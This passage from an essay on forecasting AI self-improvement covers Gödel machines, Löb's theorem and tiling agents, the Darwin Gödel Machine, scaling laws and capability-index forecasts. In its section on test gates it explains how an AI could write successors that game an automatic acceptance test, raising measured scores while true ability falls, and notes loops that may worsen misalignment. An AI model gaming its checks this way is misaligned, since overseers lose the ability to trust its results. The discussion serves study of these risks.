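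*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as trusting that a future self will apply its intelligence to the right goals, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. This is called Vingean reflection, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Soares. They wanted to ensure that an agent could reason reliably about more intelligent future versions of itself. Much of this research uses formal proof, because a proof can cover every possible action without listing each one.

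### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The program begins with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and how the environment gives rewards. Its utility at any time is the total reward that it can expect from then until the end of its life. It works as follows:

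1. One part of the program does the ordinary task, such as steering a robot, while another part searches for proofs.
2. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite of the program and an attempted proof about it.
3. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now would lead to higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
4. When it finds one, the program makes the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

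If the program leaves itself unchanged, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the rule requires a rewrite to be better than continuing the search. Suppose that a rewrite would bring 5 extra units of reward, but the program could expect to find one worth 9 by searching for another hour, which would lose it 1 unit. Waiting would then bring a net gain of 8, so the program can't prove that making the first rewrite now is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine does make is globally optimal, relative to its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

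A Gödel machine would be an ideal case of predicting the result without predicting the steps. Anyone who accepts the machine's axioms can predict that every rewrite will raise its expected utility, even without knowing what the rewrites will be. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a rewrite can be provably good and still turn out badly.

The machine also has to pass over every improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some good rewrites may be out of reach even with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, the machine misses many more. Humans use unproved improvements all the time, and nobody proved that any of Karpathy's 20 edits would help. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that the limit shouldn't worry anyone because, if there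 is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

### Löb's theorem

A rewrite that changes how a program handles one task may be fairly easy to judge, but a successor that will go on proving things and acting on its proofs is harder to judge, because the parent has to accept proofs it hasn't seen. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why this is a problem.

Take a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and suppose that it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. By using numbers as codes for sentences, T can express statements about its own proofs. Write Prov(X) for "T has a proof of X". To say that T trusts its proofs of X means that T has the theorem "if Prov(X), then X". Löb's theorem states that T has this theorem only when it can prove X anyway. The argument runs as follows:

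1. Choose any statement X. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then X".
2. T can show that if Prov(L), then Prov(X). This is because a proof of L is in effect a proof of "if Prov(L), then X", and whenever T has a proof of L it can also prove that it has one. Combining these gives a proof of X.
3. Now suppose that T trusts its proofs of X, so that it has the theorem "if Prov(X), then X".
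4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "if Prov(L), then X".
5. But this is equivalent to L, so T has just proved L.
6. T can check that proof, so it also proves Prov(L).
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves X.

X could be any statement, including "1 = 2". A theory that could prove its own proofs always correct could therefore also prove that 1 = 2, which would make it useless.

Suppose a parent AI reasons with T and wants to build a child that also reasons with T. The child's code lets it take an action only after it has proved in T that the action is safe. By reading the code, the parent can establish that every action the child takes will have a safety proof, but it still needs to establish that every action the child takes will be safe. To do that, it must prove "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, it can't prove this unless T is inconsistent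 or proves every action safe anyway. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

If the parent knew which action the child would take, it could check the child's proof line by line and accept the conclusion. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. It becomes an obstacle because Vinge's principle requires the parent to approve proofs before it knows what they will be. Nik Weaver makes a similar comparison in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Accepting a single judgement by another agent is easier than affirming in advance that all its judgements will be correct, which an agent can't do even for its own present reasoning.

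The child could still be safe. People outside the system may have excellent reasons to think that T's proofs are sound, but the parent can't derive their soundness from T alone.

### A chain of weaker theories

A stronger theory can vouch for a weaker one, which suggests a way round the obstacle. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 together with axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, and build T2 from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way. A parent that reasons with T3 can then approve a child that reasons with T2, because T3 includes the assumption that T2's proofs are sound. If every generation keeps as much strength as it can, the sequence looks like this:

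| Generation | Theory it reasons with | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T3 | One that reasons with T2 |
| 2 | T2 | One that reasons with T1 |
| 3 | T1 | One that reasons with T0 |
| 4 | T0 | None in this chain |

Starting with a higher theory only delays the point at which the program runs out of approvals. A program that began with T100 and rewrote itself twelve times an hour would run out in a little over eight hours. A program would also run out if its theory let it approve a child using any of the infinitely many theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, because the child would have to use one particular theory, perhaps T5000, and would have 5,000 approvals left. Mathematicians can define infinite levels above these, but every descending sequence of such levels still ends after finitely many steps.

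Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. In a puzzle called the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new heads according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. T0 can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once, while T1 can prove the general statement. A child that reasons with T0 therefore can't prove a theorem that its parent, reasoning with T1, could. This is an odd result for a process that is supposed to produce better reasoners, though it may not matter much for designing neural networks, which rarely depends on the strength of a theory of arithmetic.

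### Partial repairs

Agents that can approve successors like themselves are called tiling agents, because the same pattern repeats in each generation, like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions for an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can approve the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength.

One construction uses an infinite list of theories. An agent using theory n can accept proofs from theory n+1 as long as n is not the code for a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The agents can confirm this condition for any particular number but can't prove that it holds for all numbers, which blocks Löb's argument. The drawback is that the starting theory proves that the condition fails for some number, and therefore that set theory is contradictory, while nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent.

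The other construction adds an unknown number k to the theory. While k is above zero, an agent may accept its successor's proofs, but with k reduced by one. People studying the system from outside can see that k can be arbitrarily large, so the approvals never have to run out. But the agent itself can't prove that k is above zero, and it is unclear what k would represent in a real agent's beliefs.

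Other researchers have changed the notion of proof or belief. Weaver proposed using a weaker notion than proof, called assertibility, and noted that this could mean limiting which parts of its code a self-modifying machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements.

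Another approach drops the demand for certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), with tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know only that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do.

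The theorem relies on strong assumptions. One is that a self-modification can change only a single response to a single observation. Another is that the agent, before knowing what it will choose, rates that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they admit that it comes close to violating Vinge's principle. They call their results mathematical sketches. The theorem is about an agent keeping its decision rule, which would help to preserve a safety property, but it doesn't show how an agent could recognise a successor that reasons better than it does.

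### Replacing proof with tests

The self-improving systems built so far don't use these methods. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for most changes to an AI system, it is impossible in practice to prove that the change will be beneficial. For instance, a seemingly useful extra tool may confuse a coding agent whose model was trained to work differently. The paper's system therefore makes each change and tests the result.

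The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
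3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and may go on to larger sets if it does well enough.
5. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The system can keep a child agent that doesn't beat its parent, which is a large departure from Schmidhuber's rule. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have ended this line. The language model and the rules for choosing parents never change.

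Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds, using Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make the modifications. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the modifications and a version without an archive. The new features included more precise file editing and the ability to attempt a problem several times and choose the best solution. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

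The agents also improved on benchmarks that the system had not rewarded, but by very different amounts. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, more than twice the original agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20.0%. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the language model inside the best SWE-bench agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, while the original agent with the same new model scored 19.0%. They take these results as evidence of general skill. That seems right, but someone who knew only that the rewarded score would rise could not have predicted how much of the improvement would carry over to other benchmarks and models.

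Even the rewarded score can overstate improvement. During the Polyglot run, the system tested agents on at most 50 tasks, and the score on those tasks rose from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark the gain was 16.5 points, nearly a third smaller. A gap like this is expected when the best of many agents is chosen on a small sample, because its score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

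Later systems have changed how the search works, but still rely on tests. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by estimating how productive their whole line of descendants will be. This would be unnecessary if an agent's own score reliably predicted what its descendants will achieve. In *Hyperagents*, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. They also point out that even today's most sophisticated systems depend on tests and criteria that people designed, and that most self-improvement loops soon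 stop making progress.

### What a test leaves unproved

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies what an automatic test of a proposed successor can guarantee. The test, called a gate, is a program that examines the successor and always returns either "accept" or "reject". An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. The paper proves that no gate can do this for all programs, using an argument much like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

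Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0, and the present program is bad. Someone who knows how the gate works can write a successor that first runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts, the successor outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the successor outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Adding randomness doesn't help if the gate must still be right at least two thirds of the time on every program.

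This is another result about all programs, so it doesn't show that a gate will fail on the successors a real AI proposes. But the trick is realistic, because an AI that can predict how a test works may produce successors that pass it without being better. Moser and colleagues admit that their mathematics is close to Rice's theorem, and see their contribution as stating precisely the problem of gaming a test.

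As with autoresearch, a time limit and a finite list of candidates remove this obstacle, because the gate can run every candidate. However, the guarantee then covers only the score a candidate reaches within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of successors in which every step raises this time-limited score and lowers the true score.

A forecast that test scores will keep rising can be correct for every generation even as the models solve fewer tasks overall. Suppose a company cares about 1,000 tasks and tests its models on 50 of them. The first model solves 400 tasks, including 20 on the test. Each new generation learns to solve one more task on the test and loses the ability to solve five tasks outside it. After ten generations, the test score has risen from 40% to 60%, but the share of all tasks the model can solve has fallen from 40% to 36%.

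The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on benchmarks it had not used are some evidence that nothing this bad happened there, but neither benchmark measures safety. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no harmful behaviour. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could make misalignment worse over successive generations.

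In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a program should modify itself only if the modification comes with a proof, and suggests that progress in verification and language models makes this worth trying again. A proof might show that a rewritten agent will never change files outside its own folder. Proving that the agent will be a better programmer would be much harder, and would first require a definition of "better".

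## Predicting the next model's scores from trends

A company can forecast how its next model will do on a particular test without a proof or a full definition of "better". Many forecasters think such scores are predictable even though the inventions behind them are not. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a country will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and AI progress may be similarly predictable if it keeps coming from many small changes.

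Developers usually make these forecasts by training small models and extrapolating to a large one built the same way, which works only once the design exists. Outsiders more often plot the scores of released models against time and extend the line. They don't need to know the next design, but they assume that whoever does the research will keep finding improvements at about the usual rate.

### Scaling laws

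A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error from its size, training data or computing power. For language models the error is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If a model always gave that token a probability of 10%, its loss would be 2.3, and at 20% it would be 1.6.

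Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Several words could reasonably follow "She opened the", so no model can predict text perfectly.
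- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data.

The constants that people usually quote from the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, according to a rule of thumb in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). With these figures, one can extrapolate from a small training run to one that uses 10,000 times as much computing power:

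| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 20 billion | 2 trillion |
| Arithmetic operations (6ND) | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.354 | 0.074 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.536 | 0.148 |
| Predicted loss | 2.58 | 1.91 |

Multiplying the parameters by 100 divides the size term by 100^0.34, or about 4.8, and multiplying the data by 100 divides the data term by about 3.6. Together, these changes raise the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token from 7.6% to 14.8%. This calculation can be done without knowing what the larger model will learn.

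The calculation assumes a particular training method, and methods change. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recounts how a 2020 scaling law seemed to favour very large models trained on relatively little data, which encouraged companies to build models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and was trained on four times as much data. It used the same computing power as Gopher and did better on a large range of tasks.

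The formula predicts a higher loss when model size and training data are badly balanced. A model with 400 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens would take as much computing power as the large run in the table, but its predicted loss would be 1.95 rather than 1.91. A well-balanced model could reach 1.95 with about a third of the computing power. Somebody who extrapolated from models with the older balance would therefore have underestimated how well a model could do with a given amount of computing power. A scaling law can predict how a known training recipe will do at a larger scale, but not whether somebody will find a better one.

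The formula also treats every token as new text, but developers who run out have to repeat old text, and each repetition helps less. Later versions of the law add terms for repeated text.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

The best-known use of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Training GPT-4 was too expensive for much trial and error at full size, so OpenAI wanted to predict how the model would turn out. It fitted a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here C is computing power, c is the floor and b is negative. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training started, without looking at any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

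Few people care about a model's loss on OpenAI's code, so the company also forecast part of a programming score. HumanEval is a set of problems that require a model to write short Python functions. For each problem, a model has a pass rate, the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell as a power of computing power:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

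Suppose that k is 0.1. A thousand times as much computing power would then halve the average. If it fell from 2 to 1, the typical pass rate would rise from 14% to 37%. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its constants.)

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. OpenAI's report plots the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. Four of the other five forecasts were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

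This was a real forecast that could have failed, but OpenAI checked the result itself and withheld GPT-4's size, data and computing power, so nobody outside the company could repeat the exercise. The omitted problems matter more for self-improvement. If small models never solve a problem, forecasters have no measurable pass rate to extrapolate, yet people most want to predict how the next model will do on the problems that current models never solve.

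OpenAI also reported a task that didn't follow the trend. The task, Hindsight Neglect, was an entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the task. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. It first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, and then a case in which the outcome doesn't match the quality of the bet. For example, someone might have a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $20, take the bet, and win. The bet loses $7 on average, so it wasn't worth taking, but a model that has learned to look only at the outcome will say it was.

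Models had been getting worse at the Hindsight Neglect task as they grew, perhaps because larger models were better at picking up the misleading pattern in its examples. GPT-4 reversed the decline. Anyone who extrapolated from smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would score worse, even though the forecast of its loss was accurate.

### Why single skills are harder to forecast than loss

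In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, but scores rose sharply above a certain size.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, the score goes from 0.1% to about 3%. At 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The underlying skill improves smoothly, but a model with p at 50% would probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, and its developers might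 conclude that it had no ability.

I think the reply is right about what happens inside many of these tasks, but it is of limited help to forecasters. They can measure the accuracy per digit in small models, extend that trend and raise the result to the tenth power, but the last step magnifies small errors. If they predict 95% per digit and the truth is 97%, they will predict a score of 60% when the model gets 74%. The strict metric is also often the one that matters, because a program with one wrong character may not run.

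Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability a model gives to the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the correct option 20% and its nearest rival 15%, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the correct option 30% but a wrong one 35%, so it answers incorrectly. The probability of the correct option has risen, as a scaling law would suggest, but the score has fallen. To forecast the score, one also has to forecast how the remaining probability will spread over the wrong options.

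Scores averaged over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) extrapolated scores to models trained with ten times as much computing power. Its forecasts of the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were wrong by about 6 percentage points on average, while its forecasts for individual tasks were wrong by about 18. This difference would be expected if individual tasks deviate from the trend in different ways that partly cancel out in the average.

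Recent work tries to improve these forecasts by including more information. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) treats a model's score as depending on both its training and how much relevant text its prompt contains. Another approach it cites, called observational scaling laws, infers a few underlying skills from the published scores of many existing models, then uses those skills to predict scores on individual tests. Outsiders can then make forecasts without training any models, although they still need some models that can do part of the task.

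### Extrapolating a capability index

The other method, extending a trend through time, is hard to apply to a single test. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) points out that AI systems master most benchmarks soon after publication, and that scores on the harder replacements aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Someone with the speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have predicted that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

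A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It uses more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Roughly, the method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

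With data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score that month, 155.1. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 266 days later, on 3 September 2026, so the forecast would be 155.1 + 15 × 266/365, or 166.0. The forecast would be 165.9 if it started from 154.7, the value of Epoch's trend line in early December. Epoch scored Astra at 167. An error of about one point in a predicted rise of eleven is very good, especially since the forecast required no knowledge of how OpenAI would build the model.

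Epoch AI also fitted a line to its data as of 1 September, just before Astra. The line rises by 14 points a year and gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% chance that the next record-setting model would score between 162.0 and 170.8. Astra's score was well inside that range, but this is a weaker test than it looks, because the range also included the existing record of 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. A forecast of no progress since June would have been inside the range too.

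In a September 2026 essay, the futurist Ramez Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A range of almost nine points therefore corresponds to a more than threefold difference in task length.

Epoch also re-estimates old models' scores as new results come in. In the data from 1 September, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. In a later edition, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives 155, 152 and 153, so the first two rose by about two points and the third stayed the same. Newly released models' scores change too. The Decoder reported a score of 159 for Claude Opus 5 in July, and by September it was 161.6. These shifts are at least as large as the error in the Astra forecast, so the near-perfect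 result above was probably partly luck. A strict test would take both models' scores from the same edition.

The trend predicted a later model less accurately. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives its index score as 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Epoch's September trend line gives about 167.9 for that date, with a 90% range that extends up to about 173.9. Fable 5.2 was therefore about 5.5 points above the line and just inside the range. Re-estimation may account for a point or two of that difference. One model near the edge isn't much evidence of a new trend, since about one in twenty should land above the range even if nothing has changed.

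### Benchmarks that moved faster than expected

Individual benchmarks have jumped far more over the same months. One example is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Fable 5 reached 88% in June. This comparison exaggerates the field's progress, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 32% in December. Even so, the best score nearly tripled in six months, while the index rose by about seven points, in line with its trend.

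These facts fit together if a benchmark is sensitive only to a certain range of capability. Suppose that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's index score, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the index score at which a model gets half the problems right) and s is the steepness. Drawing the curve through the results for GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 gives D = 155.8 and s = 0.30. It can then estimate the other models' results:

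| Model | Index score, 1 September data | Measured on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 32% | 32% (used to draw the curve) |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | about 75% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 88% | 88% (used to draw the curve) |

The fit is decent except for Opus 4.5, which was unusually weak at these problems. It isn't an independent check, because FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks Epoch uses. On this curve, a steady rise of 14 points a year takes the best model from 12% to 88% in just under a year, so the speed of the jump should not surprise anyone who trusts the index. Its start is harder to predict, because the difficulty of a new benchmark is unclear until some model gets a reasonable number of problems right.

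Scores can rise with little warning, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation measured 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for Astra in September. Mowshowitz gives 79% for Fable 5.2 in November.

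At the launch, a forecaster had almost no data to extrapolate from. By July there were two useful data points. A straight line through them predicts a score of 40% for Astra's release and 56% for Fable 5.2's, both much too low. An S-shaped curve predicts 66% and 96%, which is close for Astra but much too high for Fable 5.2.

The September and November figures are for the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On a different harness, with features OpenAI designed for managing long histories, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra, though Mowshowitz gives 98.6%. Astra's score differed by more than 35 percentage points between the two harnesses, so a forecast of it would have been meaningless unless it specified the harness.

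Some forecasts have missed, apparently because the underlying trend changed. The research project Think Fast measured how long a task AI models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, it predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of its wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes predicted for 2028. Astra was much better at tasks that require several consecutive reasoning steps, which suggests that its developers changed something specific.

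Expert judgement hasn't been a reliable substitute for extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its panel of AI experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. In 2026, it wrote that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress in general. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress and that he may be doing so too.

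### When the researchers are AI

Humans did most of the research behind all these trends, using growing amounts of computing power and, lately, a lot of help from AI. If AI systems take over the research, far more researchers could be working much faster, and a line fitted to human progress might be too low. The line might also be too high if those systems are like the coding agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, which were good at combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving. A research workforce like that might make rapid progress for a while and then stall.

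The usual reply is that trends have already continued through inventions nobody foresaw. Epoch fitted its line since September 2024 to 13 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies repeatedly changed their methods during that time in ways nobody could have listed in 2024, but the scores stayed close to the line. AI also went from writing a small part of these companies' code to writing most of it, and the line stayed straight up to September 2026, although Anthropic has reported an acceleration on an internal index. This is some evidence that gradually handing research work to AI need not break the trend, but it is limited because people still chose most of what to work on.

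The same index also provides the strongest evidence against the reply. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch finds that the best models without this ability improved by only about 6 points a year. Extending that slower line to September 2026 gives about 145, which is 22 points below Astra's score. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that gap equals more than four doublings of the time horizon. Human researchers caused this break in the trend with one kind of invention, so there is little reason to rule out another break when AI does the inventing.

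Epoch AI drew both lines with hindsight. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found a break in some of them, including the index, when reasoning models arrived. But an earlier Epoch analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, which makes it less certain that reasoning models caused the break. Whichever date is right, a forecaster who had extrapolated the old line would have been badly wrong within two years.

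Epoch's 90% ranges account for uncertainty about the scores, the slope of the line and how far individual models scatter around it, but they assume that progress continues along a single straight line. Because the slope can change, the real chance that a model will fall outside the range must be higher than 10%. How much higher depends on how likely AIs doing research are to change the slope, and past data from human researchers can't show how likely that is.

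Scaling laws depend less on who does the research. If an AI invents a new training method, it can train several small models with that method, fit a formula to their losses and predict the loss of a large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The new method might change the formula's constants or require a different formula, and the small runs would help reveal this. But the AI can make this forecast only after it has invented the method. If AI systems invent and train successors faster than people do, their developers will get less notice.

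The index is also a poor guide to when AI will be able to take over the research. Using Epoch's rule of thumb, Naam calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about four hours. In OpenAI's own data from July 2026, the task length for 80% success on internal research was only about 15 minutes, roughly the same as for the first seven months of the year as a whole. Naam acknowledges that these tasks differ from METR's. Still, the best index score rose by about seven points between December and June, while OpenAI's figure for real research barely moved.

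A trend line can at least help people notice a change in the rate of progress. If AI researchers doubled that rate to 28 points a year from September 2026, new records would rise above the old trend line by another 14 points each year. (Whether they could double it depends on the returns to research, meaning how much progress each increase in research effort produces.) The top of Epoch's 90% range is about six points above the old line, so a typical record-setting model would score above the range after roughly five months. By then its index score would imply a time horizon more than twice as long as the old trend predicts. A larger change in the rate would show up sooner, provided the company releases its best model or lets outsiders test it.

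## Predicting which research ideas will work

A trend continues only if somebody keeps finding improvements, and finding one usually means trying many ideas that fail. Anyone who could predict which ideas would work could skip the failures. This is the purpose argument on a smaller scale, since a perfectly reliable forecast of an experiment's result would make the experiment pointless. Real forecasts are much less reliable than that, and several research groups have measured their accuracy since 2025.

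Most AI research repeats the same cycle:

1. Propose: a person or an AI system suggests a change, such as a new way to filter training data.
2. Judge: somebody decides which proposals deserve computing time.
3. Run: somebody writes the code and trains a model with the change.
4. Select: the researchers compare the results and keep the changes that seem to have helped.
5. Build in: they add those changes to the next large model.

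Prediction matters most when researchers judge which experiments are worth running. Research taste is skill at making that judgment before running any of them. Researchers also make predictions when they stop an unpromising run early or bet that a change that helped a small model will help a large one.

### What better judgement is worth

Suppose that 2% of ideas succeed and researchers try them in random order. They will need 1/0.02, or 50, runs on average for each success. If better judgement raises the success rate among the ideas they run to 10%, they will need only 10. (These are averages. At 2%, there is still a 36% chance that 50 runs produce nothing.)

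The judge doesn't have to be especially accurate to achieve this. If 20 out of 1,000 ideas would work, a judge who approves 80% of the good ideas and 15% of the bad ones approves 16 good ideas and 147 bad ones, so about 10% of the approved ideas work. The table shows how other judges would do with the same 1,000 ideas.

| Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Approved ideas that work | Runs per success |
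|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2% | 50 |
| 64% | 36% | 3.5% | 29 |
| 77% | 23% | 6.4% | 16 |
| 80% | 15% | 9.8% | 10 |
| 95% | 5% | 28% | 4 |

Cutting the number of runs fivefold speeds up research by less than five times, because successful ideas still have to be built in. If each run takes a day and building in a success takes 20 days, going from 50 runs per success to 10 cuts the time per improvement from 70 days to 30. The judge also can't add good ideas to the pool, and the one that raises the success rate to 10% rejects four of the 20 good ideas in it.

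### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested this kind of judgement directly. A forecaster reads a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicts which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The pairs came from AI conference papers, and the descriptions left out the results. The dataset had 6,000 pairs for training and another 1,585 human-checked pairs for testing.
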